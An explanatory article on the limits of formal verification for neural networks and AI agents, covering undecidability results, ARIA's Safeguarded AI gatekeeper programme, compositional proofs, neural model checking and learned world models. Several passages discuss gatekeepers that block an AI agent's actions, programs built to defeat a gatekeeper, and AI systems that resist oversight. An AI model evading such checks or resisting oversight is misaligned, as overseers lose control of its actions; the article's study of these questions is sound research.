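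In the proof, the network simulates an arbitrary computer program. It stores the program's memory, a string of bits, as the digits of a number in base 4, writing 1 for each 0 and 3 for each 1. The string 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is 31/64. If the first bit is 0, the number is at most 1/2, and if it is 1, the number is at least 3/4. A ReLU network can compute only continuous functions, but this gap lets it read the bit. Multiplying the number by 4 and subtracting the first digit then brings the next digit to the front.

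Verifiers check whole boxes of inputs, and almost no point in a box is a valid encoding. Bournez and colleagues therefore use one of the network's four numbers to flag an input permanently once the network reads an invalid digit. Any function built from ReLU neurons must also be continuous, which is easy to overlook. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) points out that an earlier undecidability proof, for agents without memory, wrongly uses ReLU neurons to build a step function, which has a sudden jump.

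The construction needs numbers of unlimited precision. A 64-bit number holds at most 32 digits in base 4, so the simulated program would soon run out of memory. On a real chip, four such numbers have at most 2²⁵⁶ joint values. The network is therefore a finite transition system, so the problem is decidable, though there are far too many states to check one by one.

A neural controller in a closed loop is also a function applied repeatedly. Bournez and colleagues conclude that the computation needed for verification grows with the number of steps rather than the width of the network. This fits the competition results for neural controllers, where balancing a pole for 500 steps was among the hardest problems even though it has only four variables.

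### Graphs and text of any length

A graph neural network takes a graph, such as a molecule or a road map, as input and passes information between neighbouring nodes. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that verification is undecidable for networks that classify whole graphs of unlimited size, if the nodes can have enough neighbours and detailed enough labels.

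Verification becomes decidable if the network classifies a single node and the number of neighbours each node can have is limited. In a three-layer network, the classification depends only on nodes within three steps of the one being classified. If each node has at most ten neighbours, that is at most 911 nodes.

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each position in a text influences the others. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) ask whether any text makes a given transformer return a given answer. Most safety questions include this one. For example, "the network never accepts a text with a forbidden word" is false exactly when the network accepts some text that contains one.

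They proved the problem undecidable for texts of any length. Their proof assumes that attention goes only to the highest-scoring positions and that the network receives detailed information about each position. The result still holds if the number of bits in each calculation grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Real models normally spread attention over all positions with a function called softmax. According to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), Sälzer and colleagues have since proved undecidability for two-layer softmax transformers, but the one-layer case remains open.

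*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) reports much the same pattern for state space models, a recurrent alternative to transformers. The table compares three architectures.

| Architecture | No limits | Limited time or input length | Fixed precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ReLU network, run repeatedly | Undecidable | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete | Decidable |
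| State space model | Undecidable | NP-complete, or PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME | PSPACE-complete for one common type |
| Transformer | Undecidable | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

Where a cell has two entries, the complexity depends on how one measures the size of the problem. The problem is NP-complete if a limit of 1,000 steps counts as 1,000, but it can be NEXPTIME-complete if the limit counts as four, its number of digits. NEXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

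A length limit makes the problem decidable because it leaves finitely many texts to try. Fixed precision also makes it decidable, but less directly. If a recurrent network stores D numbers of k bits each, it has at most 2ᵏᴰ states, so it must enter some state twice when it processes a text of more than 2ᵏᴰ tokens. Deleting the part of the text between the two visits leaves the final answer unchanged. Therefore, if any text produces a bad answer, some text of at most 2ᵏᴰ tokens does too.

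*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) uses a common simplification in which attention picks a single position. It shows that a transformer of modest size can count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, where N grows with the transformer's size. For N = 10, this number has 309 digits. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, so the known algorithms need doubly exponential time.

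A transformer could therefore behave well on every text that anyone will ever type and still violate its specification on a longer one. Such a violation has no practical importance, so a specification for a language model should always state a length limit. Deployed models already have a length limit and calculate with fixed precision so, strictly speaking, the undecidability theorems do not apply to them, but the problem may still be far too large to solve.

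### Judging arbitrary programs

Some systems have no natural limit, such as an AI agent that writes and runs its own programs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks whether a gatekeeper could judge every such program from its code. He considers three rules:

- The program never performs a forbidden operation.
- It publishes the same output whichever of two values a secret has.
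- It eventually answers every request.

Pérez-Acle proves that if a gatekeeper must support each verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time, it cannot approve every program that obeys a given rule and reject every other program.

For the forbidden operation, the proof takes any program M and builds a new program that runs M and then performs the operation. The new program is safe exactly when M never halts. A gatekeeper that could certify every safe program could therefore also identify every program that never halts, which Turing's theorem rules out. Violations are easier to confirm, because running the program long enough exposes any of them. For secrecy and for answering requests, a gatekeeper can confirm neither every violation nor every case of compliance.

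One of his examples is a short program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody has proved the conjecture in almost 300 years.

He also shows how to build a safe program that a given gatekeeper fails to recognise as safe. The program searches for the gatekeeper's evidence that the program itself is safe, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. If the gatekeeper never approves an unsafe program, no such evidence exists, so the program searches forever and never performs the operation. The program is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's code.

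A time limit of T steps makes all three rules decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps. But a program can compute the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and then do the opposite. A gatekeeper that is always right therefore needs about T steps on some programs, so it is no faster than running them in a sandbox.

Pérez-Acle tested how often this obstacle matters on 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, about 1.6% of them unsafe. An 8-step test missed 30% of the unsafe programs among the longest, while a 128-step test missed none at any length. He then tested eight gatekeepers on programs written to defeat them, and only the one that used its whole time budget was ever right. The obstacle is therefore rare in random code but certain against an opponent who knows the gatekeeper. Code written by an AI agent is neither random nor necessarily hostile, so these figures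 don't show how often a real gatekeeper would fail.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, describes a self-modifying system as a sequence of programs and a rule Φ that turns each one into the next. He proves that if Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, under some technical conditions no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next step changes its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem, which states that every nontrivial property of what programs compute is undecidable.

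He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. Suppose engineers retrain the braking car's network every night but keep the same proved monitor and fallback controller around it. The car may drive differently every day, but every version satisfies the invariant as long as the distance measurements are correct and retraining cannot alter the monitor. The theorem does not apply, because this Φ never turns a safe car into an unsafe one.

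Gumbau Mezquita would probably reply that such a system is no longer fully general, since he counts shielding among the measures that sacrifice something for safety. The disagreement is then partly about what "general" means. A designer who needs a guarantee can still choose a system with a fixed safety core.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no gate for screening proposed updates can both accept every improvement and reject every other update. The difficult updates are those whose behaviour depends on the gate's decision. Safety requires only that the gate accept no bad updates. A gate can achieve this by rejecting every update it cannot prove is good, but it will miss some good ones. If there are finitely many proposals and each evaluation has a time limit, the gate can check them all.

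### What follows from these theorems

All these results rule out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but it may still be possible to prove a particular program safe. Despite Turing's theorem, engineers have verified an operating-system kernel, a compiler and more than a hundred open-source libraries. Dantsin and Wolpert make the same point about recurrent networks.

Even the program that Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper cannot certify is an example. The argument showing this also proves that the program is safe, as long as the gatekeeper is never wrong. An engineer could add this proof to a larger gatekeeper, but the larger gatekeeper would fail to certify a new program of the same kind.

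The usual remedy for undecidability is to accept only programs that come with a safety proof or belong to a class that is easy to check. Linux does this with eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside its kernel. This approach also rejects some safe programs, but programmers can usually rewrite them. Undecidability is therefore a serious obstacle only for someone who must accept every safe program, whoever wrote it. The approach suits AI agents well, because the agent submitting a program has to supply the proof.

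### Transformers with a proof

Results on transformers show a trade-off between the size of the model and the number of inputs that the proof covers.

The vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition have at most 76,000 parameters, and each proof covers only slight noise around one small photograph.

The bounds on the probability that Llama-3.2 and Qwen-3 would leak an email address apply to much larger models, with more than half a billion parameters in even the smallest version of either. But each bound covers only one prompt. The verifier runs the model on possible beginnings of a reply and adds up their probabilities, so it doesn't have to analyse how the weights respond to a range of inputs. The computation required depends on how many beginnings it has to examine. A FlashProve certificate covers even less, since it shows only which model produced one reply.

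It is much harder to give such a proof for all prompts than for one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* shows that checking whether a given prompt causes a leak takes one run of the model, but proving that no prompt in a finite set does so is co-NP-complete, which is as hard as proving that a 3-SAT problem has no solution. This holds even for transformers with two layers and one attention unit in each.

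In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to cover every input by first working out how a network functions. They trained small transformers to return the largest number in a short list. With 64 possible numbers and four places in the list, checking every list takes 16.8 million runs. But if the network works by attending more to larger numbers and then copying the one it attends to most, a proof can check these two steps separately, using pairs of numbers instead of whole lists.

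They wrote 102 versions of such proofs and applied them to 151 trained networks. Each proof gives a lower limit on the network's accuracy over all inputs. Shorter proofs required a better understanding of the network, and explanations that matched its workings more closely gave tighter limits. The main difficulty was that parts of the weights had no recognisable structure. A proof has to assume the worst case for each of these parts, and the errors add up from one step to the next.

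Later work remained at a similar scale. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that combine two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects. There are only 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof took a third as long as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. No published proof of this type appears to cover a language model's behaviour on ordinary text.

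When the problem is too large to verify, the designer can shrink the set of inputs, shorten the time horizon or train the network to be easier to verify, for instance by using whole sets of states in training. If none of this is enough, the designer has to write the specification for an interface outside the network, where the network's size no longer matters.

### When the definition or the model is missing

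An undecidable property can still be clearly defined. Pérez-Acle's three rules are short, exact formulas, but there is no procedure for checking them. By contrast, nobody can write "The assistant never gives harmful advice" as a formula.

An easy way to detect a missing definition is to have several people label the same 20 runs as acceptable or not. If they still disagree after discussing the cases, no formula can match all their judgements. The remedy is to specify a narrower property about events that a program can observe. If no observable event comes close to what people care about, as with much of the advice a chatbot gives, formal verification currently offers no remedy.

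A missing model of the environment has a different symptom. When the designer widens the model until it permits everything in the recorded data, no useful controller can be proved safe. Suppose a pedestrian may step onto the road at any moment, as little as 10 m ahead of the car. With the usual brakes and half-second delay, the car can stop in time only if it never drives faster than 8.4 m/s (30 km/h).

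That is a valid proof and may be the right answer on a residential street. On a faster road, the designer has to assume that pedestrians behave better than the worst case, find evidence for this assumption, and monitor whether it holds.

### What published studies cover

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, reviewed peer-reviewed experiments published between 2020 and June 2025. They searched four digital libraries and found 46 studies that apply formal methods directly to machine learning in safety-critical settings. They sorted these into eight groups:

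- reachability analysis
- solvers for logical formulas
- integer programming
- model checking
- runtime verification
- shielding
- control barrier functions
- methods that verify limits on risk

The gaps they found include poor scaling to large models, weak links between verification and training, and little real-world validation. They list language models among the topics for future research.

The field contains more work than these 46 studies, because Newcomb and Ochoa excluded preprints, studies of security, studies of autonomous systems in general and papers that mention neither "formal methods" nor "formal verification". They also grouped the studies by method, so a designer cannot tell from the groups which kinds of system existing methods cannot reach. To find out, the designer would have to apply the four questions to each kind.

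### Five classes of system

**Systems that learn after deployment.** A proof about a network holds only for the weights it had at the time, so the designer has to repeat the proof for every update. The best tool needs up to two minutes for each ACAS Xu property, which is fast enough for nightly updates but not for a network that changes ten times a second. This is a bigger obstacle than the theorems on self-modification, because verifying one updated network of fixed size is decidable. A proof about all future versions would also need a model of the environment, which is missing because nobody can say in advance what data the system will learn from. A fixed monitor avoids both problems if there is a safe fallback action.

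**Vision-based control over long horizons.** At ten frames a second, an hour of driving requires 36,000 passes through the network, and set-based methods already have difficulty with 500. Nobody has a trustworthy model of the camera images either. Akinwande and colleagues' braking proof covers a short manoeuvre and relies on an image generator trained in a simulator. A perception contract can support a proof that holds for unlimited time, but only if the network always conforms to the contract, and no one has proved that it does for real camera images.

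**Contact-rich robots.** When a robot hand turns a key, the surfaces at each possible point of contact can be apart, sticking or sliding. Ten such points give 59,049 combinations, and about 7 × 10²³ sequences of five combinations. Slight differences in position also change which surfaces touch first, so a set of states soon splits into many pieces.

The model is also doubtful, because friction varies with dust and wear. The standard equations for rigid bodies with friction sometimes have several solutions or none. *Lyapunov Analysis of Rigid Body Systems with Impacts and Friction via Sums-of-Squares* (Posa, Tobenkin and Tedrake, 2013) computes stability certificates for simple models with contact, but a hand with many joints and a learned controller is far beyond what that work covers.

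**Many interacting agents.** The finite model of the braking car has about a thousand states, so a model of ten such cars has about 10³⁰. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* shows that checking temporal-logic properties is undecidable in general when the agents have recurrent networks.

Estimating how often a system fails is also difficult. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, even for a single time step, computing the exact share of inputs that violate a property is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a 3-SAT problem.

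The most useful approach is to divide the problem into pairs. If every car in a lane keeps a safe distance from the one in front, a proof about two cars covers a queue of any length. At a junction, where each driver's duty depends on what several others do, the problem is much harder to divide this way.

**Systems whose safety depends on human reactions.** A system can change how people behave, which can make a model of their behaviour wrong. If pedestrians learn that automated cars always brake, more of them may step into the road, and data from before the cars arrived would not show this. A car's designer can at least assume physical limits on what people do, as RSS does when it assumes a maximum braking force for the car in front. The resulting theorem holds only while everyone stays within these limits. People's responses to a system that advises or persuades them have no comparable physical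 limits, and "manipulation", for example, has no accepted formal definition.

| Class | Main obstacle | Best partial result |
|---|---|---|
| Learns after deployment | Repeated proofs; unknown future data | A new proof for each update of a small network, or a fixed monitor with a safe fallback |
| Vision-based control over long horizons | Too many steps; no trustworthy model of images | Proofs for short manoeuvres with generated images; perception contracts with measured error bounds |
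| Contact-rich robots | Too many contact sequences; uncertain friction | Stability certificates for simple mechanical models |
| Many interacting agents | Too many joint states; undecidable with unlimited memory | Proofs about pairs that extend to a whole lane |
| Depends on human reactions | No trustworthy model of people; often no accepted definition | Worst-case proofs within physical limits on what people do |

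## Extending formal modelling to more kinds of system

Some systems are beyond today's methods because they mix several kinds of behaviour. Others are too large to verify in one piece, or nobody has a trustworthy model of their surroundings. Researchers are working on each of these limits. The British agency ARIA funds part of this work through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

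### One language for mixed models

A system such as the braking car may need several classes of model at once. Each class has its own notation and tools, and engineers have to carry results from one to another by hand. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann proposes a common foundation for expressing and combining all these modelling languages.

The foundation should handle state spaces that are infinite or continuous, and behaviour that is deterministic, random or nondeterministic. A state space need only be σ-compact, which for ordinary space means that a sequence of closed, bounded pieces covers it. An endless road is σ-compact, because the stretches within 1 km of the start, within 2 km, within 3 km and so on cover all of it. The foundation should also represent Knightian uncertainty, as well as Bayesian uncertainty, in which a probability expresses how strongly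 someone believes something and changes with new evidence.

The programme hopes to use category theory to extend formal modelling to more kinds of system. Category theory is a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the connections between them and how those connections combine. Circuits, hybrid automata and Petri nets (diagrams in which tokens move between places) all consist of objects related under fixed rules. If mathematicians can work out once how such diagrams combine, the result should apply to every modelling language of this type.

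Two small models from the braking car show what combining means. Each is a Moore machine, which has a state, an output that depends only on that state, and a rule that gives the next state from the present state and an input. Both advance in steps of a tenth of a second:

- **The brake** has a state n between 0 and 5. If the command is "brake", n rises by one until it reaches 5, and if the command is "release", n returns to 0. The output is a deceleration of 6 m/s² when n is 5 and zero otherwise.
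- **The car** has a distance d and a speed v as its state. Its input is a deceleration, its next state follows from the usual equations of motion, and its output is d.

Connecting the brake's output to the car's input gives a single machine with state (n, d, v), whose only input is the command. If it starts at (0, 50, 20) and the command stays at "brake", it reaches (5, 40, 20) after half a second and (5, 38.03, 19.4) one step later.

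The result is again a Moore machine, so an engineer can connect it to a controller in the same way. Category theory requires that joining the brake to the car and then adding the controller give the same machine as joining the controller to the brake and then adding the car. This keeps large models from depending on the order in which people assembled them.

In the ARIA-funded paper *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) show how to connect other classes of model by the same method. Only the result of the update rule changes. The rule returns a single next state in a deterministic model, a set of possible next states in a nondeterministic one, a probability distribution in a random one, and a rate of change in a differential equation. If the brakes may take hold after either five or seven steps, the brake's rule returns a set, but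 the wiring stays the same.

Mixing these kinds of behaviour in one model is harder. Suppose a car swerves left or right at random, with equal probability, and a pedestrian also jumps left or right, with unknown probabilities. If the pedestrian jumps before the car swerves, they collide with probability 50%, whichever way the pedestrian jumps. If the pedestrian jumps afterwards, the worst-case probability is 100%. A language that combines chance with nondeterminism therefore must record what each agent can observe and when.

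Expressing a system in a formal language also does not guarantee that it can be verified. Reachability is already undecidable for hybrid automata, so no algorithm can settle every question that can be stated in a broader language. The programme instead plans to have AI agents search for certificates, which a small trusted program would check.

Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this plan to the relational model that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, which became the basis of the database language SQL. The programme aims to build a database for models, specifications and proofs that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. Many AI agents could work on their own copies at the same time and merge the results.

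### The funded projects and CatColab

The tooling page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects. Judging by their titles, roughly nine are mainly about category theory. Among the others, Alessandro Abate's team at Oxford is working on certifying AI agents, and Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic. Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey are developing a logic for verified machine learning, and Stefano Gogioso's company Hashberg is looking for faster calculations for verifying neural networks.

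The projects are meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the new languages. In May 2026, Ammann still described this definition as a goal. The published results are narrower and include the rules by Capucci and Myers and a method for verifying hardware with neural networks.

CatColab, an online tool from the Topos Institute, gives an idea of what using such a language could be like. Several people can build a formal model together as a diagram, choosing between notations such as Petri nets or diagrams of which quantities raise or lower each other. Each notation has its own rules. Ammann lists CatColab among the works behind the programme. It is mainly for describing how a system is organised, so it does not yet show that the approach can produce safety proofs.

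A good test of the common language would be to model the complete braking car, including its discrete brake logic, continuous motion, random misses and a brake delay known only within bounds. Two teams would model different parts in different notations, then combine the models to obtain one checked limit on the probability of a collision. The common language would have proved useful if this took less work than using today's separate tools and outsiders could repeat it on a system in real use.

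### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

ARIA started the programme with a more direct aim, set out in its thesis of early 2024. It planned to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The AI would act only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that verifies its proposals. ARIA hoped that a successful demonstration would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only in this way.

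ARIA set aside £18 million, almost a third of the current budget, for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning this required. It paid for a first phase in which up to five teams had three and a half months to write full proposals. It then cancelled the award and moved the money to the modelling and verification tools.

ARIA also changed the programme's applications and now puts cybersecurity first. A call for teams to build or attack verified security-critical components was open until 1 July 2026. ARIA dropped a planned second call for projects on physical systems, though the first projects will run to completion. One of them models pharmaceutical supply chains, after interviews with more than 80 people who work in them. Ammann replaced the founding director, David Dalrymple, who became technical adviser.

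According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, general AI models improved faster than the programme had projected, so building tools that any future model could use seemed better than training a specialised model to use them. ARIA also says this progress disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection against people who can use a similar model without one. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

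General models wrote the software proofs of October 2026 without a specialised system from ARIA, which supports the first of these reasons. But Claude wrote its proofs in Rocq, an existing tool, which weakens the case for a new foundation to verify ordinary software. The case is stronger for systems that mix software, physics and chance, and ARIA has postponed most of its work on those.

The change of plan probably makes useful results more likely by 2027. However, the programme will provide less evidence about its original question, whether a gatekeeper can make a powerful AI system safe. Verified software limits the damage an AI system can do by hacking, but it does not restrict the system's other actions.

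### Joining proofs about separate parts

A joint model of several cars soon becomes too large to check. In 1985 Amir Pnueli proposed assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers prove a contract for each part separately, without building the joint model. Capucci and Myers state a general rule for when such proofs can be combined.

Each part has a set of safe states φ, an assumption α about its inputs and a guarantee γ about its outputs. The rule has four conditions:

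1. If a part is in a safe state and its input satisfies its α, its next state is safe.
2. If a part is in a safe state, its output satisfies its γ.
3. The guarantees of all the parts, together with the assumption about inputs from outside, imply the assumption of every part.
4. The guarantees of all the parts imply the guarantee for the whole system.

If these conditions hold and every part starts in a safe state, then every part stays safe and the whole system meets its guarantee, as long as the outside inputs satisfy their assumption.

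The proof shows that if all parts are safe at one step, all guarantees hold, so all assumptions hold, and all parts are safe at the next step. The argument is not circular even if the parts form a loop, because each part's current output depends only on its current state.

For the brake, let n = 5 be the only safe state. The brake's assumption is that the command is "brake", and its guarantee is a deceleration of 6 m/s². For the car, let the safe states be those with d ≥ 2 + v²/12. The car's assumption is a deceleration of 6 m/s², and its guarantee is d ≥ 2. The brake's guarantee matches the car's assumption, so the combined system keeps d ≥ 2 once the brakes are on, provided that d ≥ 2 + v²/12 at that point. If a supplier replaces the brake with one that delivers only 5 m/s², the third condition fails, and the engineers can see which connection is at fault without repeating the other proofs.

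Capucci and Myers extend the rule to Lyapunov functions, which show that a system settles at a target. They use a version for systems with inputs, where a small disturbance may cause only a small deviation. Suppose two cars follow each other and deviate from their target speeds by e₁ and e₂. The front car is subject to a disturbance a, such as wind, and the rear car copies half of the front car's deviation:

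ė₁ = −e₁ + a,
ė₂ = −e₂ + 0.5e₁.

With V₁ = e₁² and V₂ = e₂², the inequality 2xy ≤ x² + y² gives a certificate for each car:

V̇₁ ≤ a² − V₁,
V̇₂ ≤ 0.25V₁ − V₂.

Adding the two lines gives V̇ ≤ a² − 0.75V for the sum V = V₁ + V₂. If the disturbance never exceeds 1 m/s, V settles at or below 1.33, and neither car ends up more than about 1.2 m/s off its target speed. The exact limits for the two cars are 1 and 0.5 m/s, so joining the proofs loses some precision.

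The connection between the cars uses up 0.25 of the front car's rate of decay. Capucci and Myers call this amount slack and add it up over all the connections. When every term is proportional to V, the total slack must be less than 1. In general, r minus the total slack at r must be zero at r = 0 and keep rising without limit as r grows.

If the rear car copied 1.5 times the deviation instead of half, the slack would be 2.25 and the test would fail. The pair would still be stable, as the weighted sum 4V₁ + V₂ proves, so a failed test may mean only that the certificates need rescaling. But if each car copied 1.5 times the other's deviation, equal deviations would grow without limit, and no choice of certificates could prove the pair stable, even though each car is stable by itself.

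Control theorists already knew that stable systems in a chain remain stable. The paper adds a single set of rules for finite machines, random processes and differential equations. It also includes a rule for moving a proof from a simplified model to a detailed one. For example, a proof about distance and speed carries over to a model that also tracks engine temperature, if the temperature does not affect the motion.

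The paper contains only the mathematics, and Capucci and Myers leave tools to future work. To show that the approach works, a tool would have to verify a system that existing verifiers cannot handle as one joint model. Any comparison with existing verifiers should include the time needed to find the contracts, because the rule checks assumptions and guarantees but does not supply them.

### Neural networks as certificates for hardware

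Barrier and Lyapunov functions can certify physical systems, and a neural network can serve as a certificate for a digital circuit. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) used neural networks this way for circuit designs with requirements in linear temporal logic. ARIA funded part of the work.

One of their examples is a buffer that fills up to seven packets and then empties again. The requirement is G F full ∧ G F empty, which means that the buffer is full again and again, and also empty again and again. The method has four steps:

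1. A standard tool turns the negation of the requirement into an automaton that follows the circuit and recognises violations. A run violates the requirement if the automaton passes through certain marked states infinitely often.
2. A simulator produces random runs of the circuit and the automaton together.
3. Training looks for a network that assigns a number to every joint state. The number must fall whenever the automaton leaves a marked state, and it must never rise.
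4. A logic solver checks these two conditions for every possible step, and any counterexample goes back into training, as with learned barrier functions.

The number has a lower limit, so it cannot fall forever. If a valid network exists, no run can pass through the marked states infinitely often, and the circuit meets its requirement. For the buffer, one such number is the number of steps until the buffer is next full. While the automaton is checking for a run in which the buffer never fills again, this number falls from 8 to 1, and then the buffer fills.

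The researchers tested the method on 194 tasks, which they made by varying the size of ten common circuit designs. Each tool had up to five hours per task.

| Tool | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Neural model checking | 180 |
| Leading commercial tool | 156 |
| nuXmv | 117 |
| ABC, an academic model checker | 57 |
| Second commercial tool | 0 |

The neural method completed as many tasks in less than eight minutes as nuXmv did in five hours. It was faster than both academic tools on 67% of the tasks, at least ten times faster on 34% and at least a hundred times faster on 4%. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers, one of eight neurons and one of five. Checking usually took longer than training, and only four tasks needed a second round of training.

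The method failed on all ten tasks for one design, a VGA display controller, because training never produced a network that met the conditions even on the sampled runs. The leading commercial tool completed all ten. The neural method was also slower on easy problems, taking minutes for a data-transmission circuit that the other tools verified in under a second. Since the 194 tasks are variations on only ten designs, the totals may not predict performance on other circuits.

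Later work extends the idea to probabilistic systems. Capucci and Myers cite two papers from 2025, one co-written by Giacobbe, that also pair a system with an automaton but use supermartingales as certificates. These certificates cover a wide class of requirements, including all of linear temporal logic.

The fairest test would be an independent competition using unrelated industrial designs that the developers have not seen. For systems beyond hardware, the useful result would be a certificate for a program or machine that existing tools cannot verify at all.

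### Learned world models with a measured error

All these methods need someone to supply the model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents learn the model themselves, in a form a verifier can analyse, and measure how far it is from reality. The paper is a research agenda and proves no new bound, but it builds on earlier methods for learning models with a measurable error.

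Such a model is an abstraction, which means that it groups many real situations into one simplified state. Its error at a step is the largest difference between the probability it gives to any next event and the real probability. If ε is the average error over the steps the real system takes, the simplest bound is

P(failure within n steps in reality) ≤ P(failure within n steps in the model) + nε.

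Suppose a warehouse robot takes 500 steps per delivery, and a verifier finds a collision probability of 0.1% in the model. If ε is 0.00001, the real probability is at most 0.6%. If ε is 0.001, the bound is 50.1%, which is useless.

The bound has three requirements. The simplified states must show whether a collision has happened. The robot must choose its actions from these simplified states, so that the verifier analyses the policy that the robot runs. The error must be averaged over the situations that this policy visits. Even in a warehouse where nothing is random, showing with 95% confidence that ε is at most 0.00001 takes about 300,000 independent steps without a wrong prediction.

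The third requirement is hardest to meet for an agent that keeps learning. In Delgrange's example, a robot trained in the main corridor considers a shortcut it has rarely used. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but its data include none of the forklift trucks that drive there. The error measured in the corridor does not apply to the shortcut, so the verifier should treat it as uncertified until the robot has more data. Delgrange says current error estimates are conservative and often assume either fixed data or a fully explored environment.

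One remedy, called safe policy improvement, keeps every model that fits the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. This works for small problems with fixed data. Delgrange and colleagues published a version for deep learning in 2026, but it does not yet include a practical algorithm that uses the world model to choose actions.

Delgrange also suggests that a language model could write a small program that models an unfamiliar area, which a model checker such as Storm would then analyse. If a corridor were blocked, the language model would revise the program and the specification, and the robot would plan a new route. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes a system that accepts a program as a world model only if it exactly reproduces laws of the environment that people have already declared symbolically. The program's predictions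 then add no error of their own, however many steps they cover, so any remaining error is in the declared laws or in perception. This suits a board game, but for a warehouse somebody would still have to show that the declared laws describe how the forklift drivers behave.

Researchers would have a convincing result if they published a limit on a robot's failure rate before it started work, and the actual rate then stayed below that limit as the robot's policy and surroundings changed. The limit would have to be low enough to matter, since a limit of 50% is easy to meet.

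### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to write *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. It names three areas as critical in view of the past year: preventing and preparing for misuse, making openly released models safe, and finding evaluations and controls that work on AI systems that resist oversight. Formal verification is not one of the three, though the document does not rank all its topics.

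Casper and Mindermann write that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, but that further work may lead to practical, quantitative assurances. Among the longer-term methods for checking whether a system works as specified, they mention verifiable models of how AI systems affect their environment and systems built from smaller verified parts. These are close to the aims of Delgrange and of Capucci and Myers. Casper and Mindermann also discuss an AI system similar to the gatekeeper, without goals of its own, that would estimate whether another system's proposed action breaks a safety specification and block the action if the risk is too high.

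The modest place of formal verification is more likely due to the urgency of the three critical areas than to a lack of supporters. The steering committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who all co-wrote the proposal for guaranteed safe AI with Dalrymple. The three areas concern harms and testing problems that already exist, while most methods for extending formal models have not yet been used outside the laboratory.
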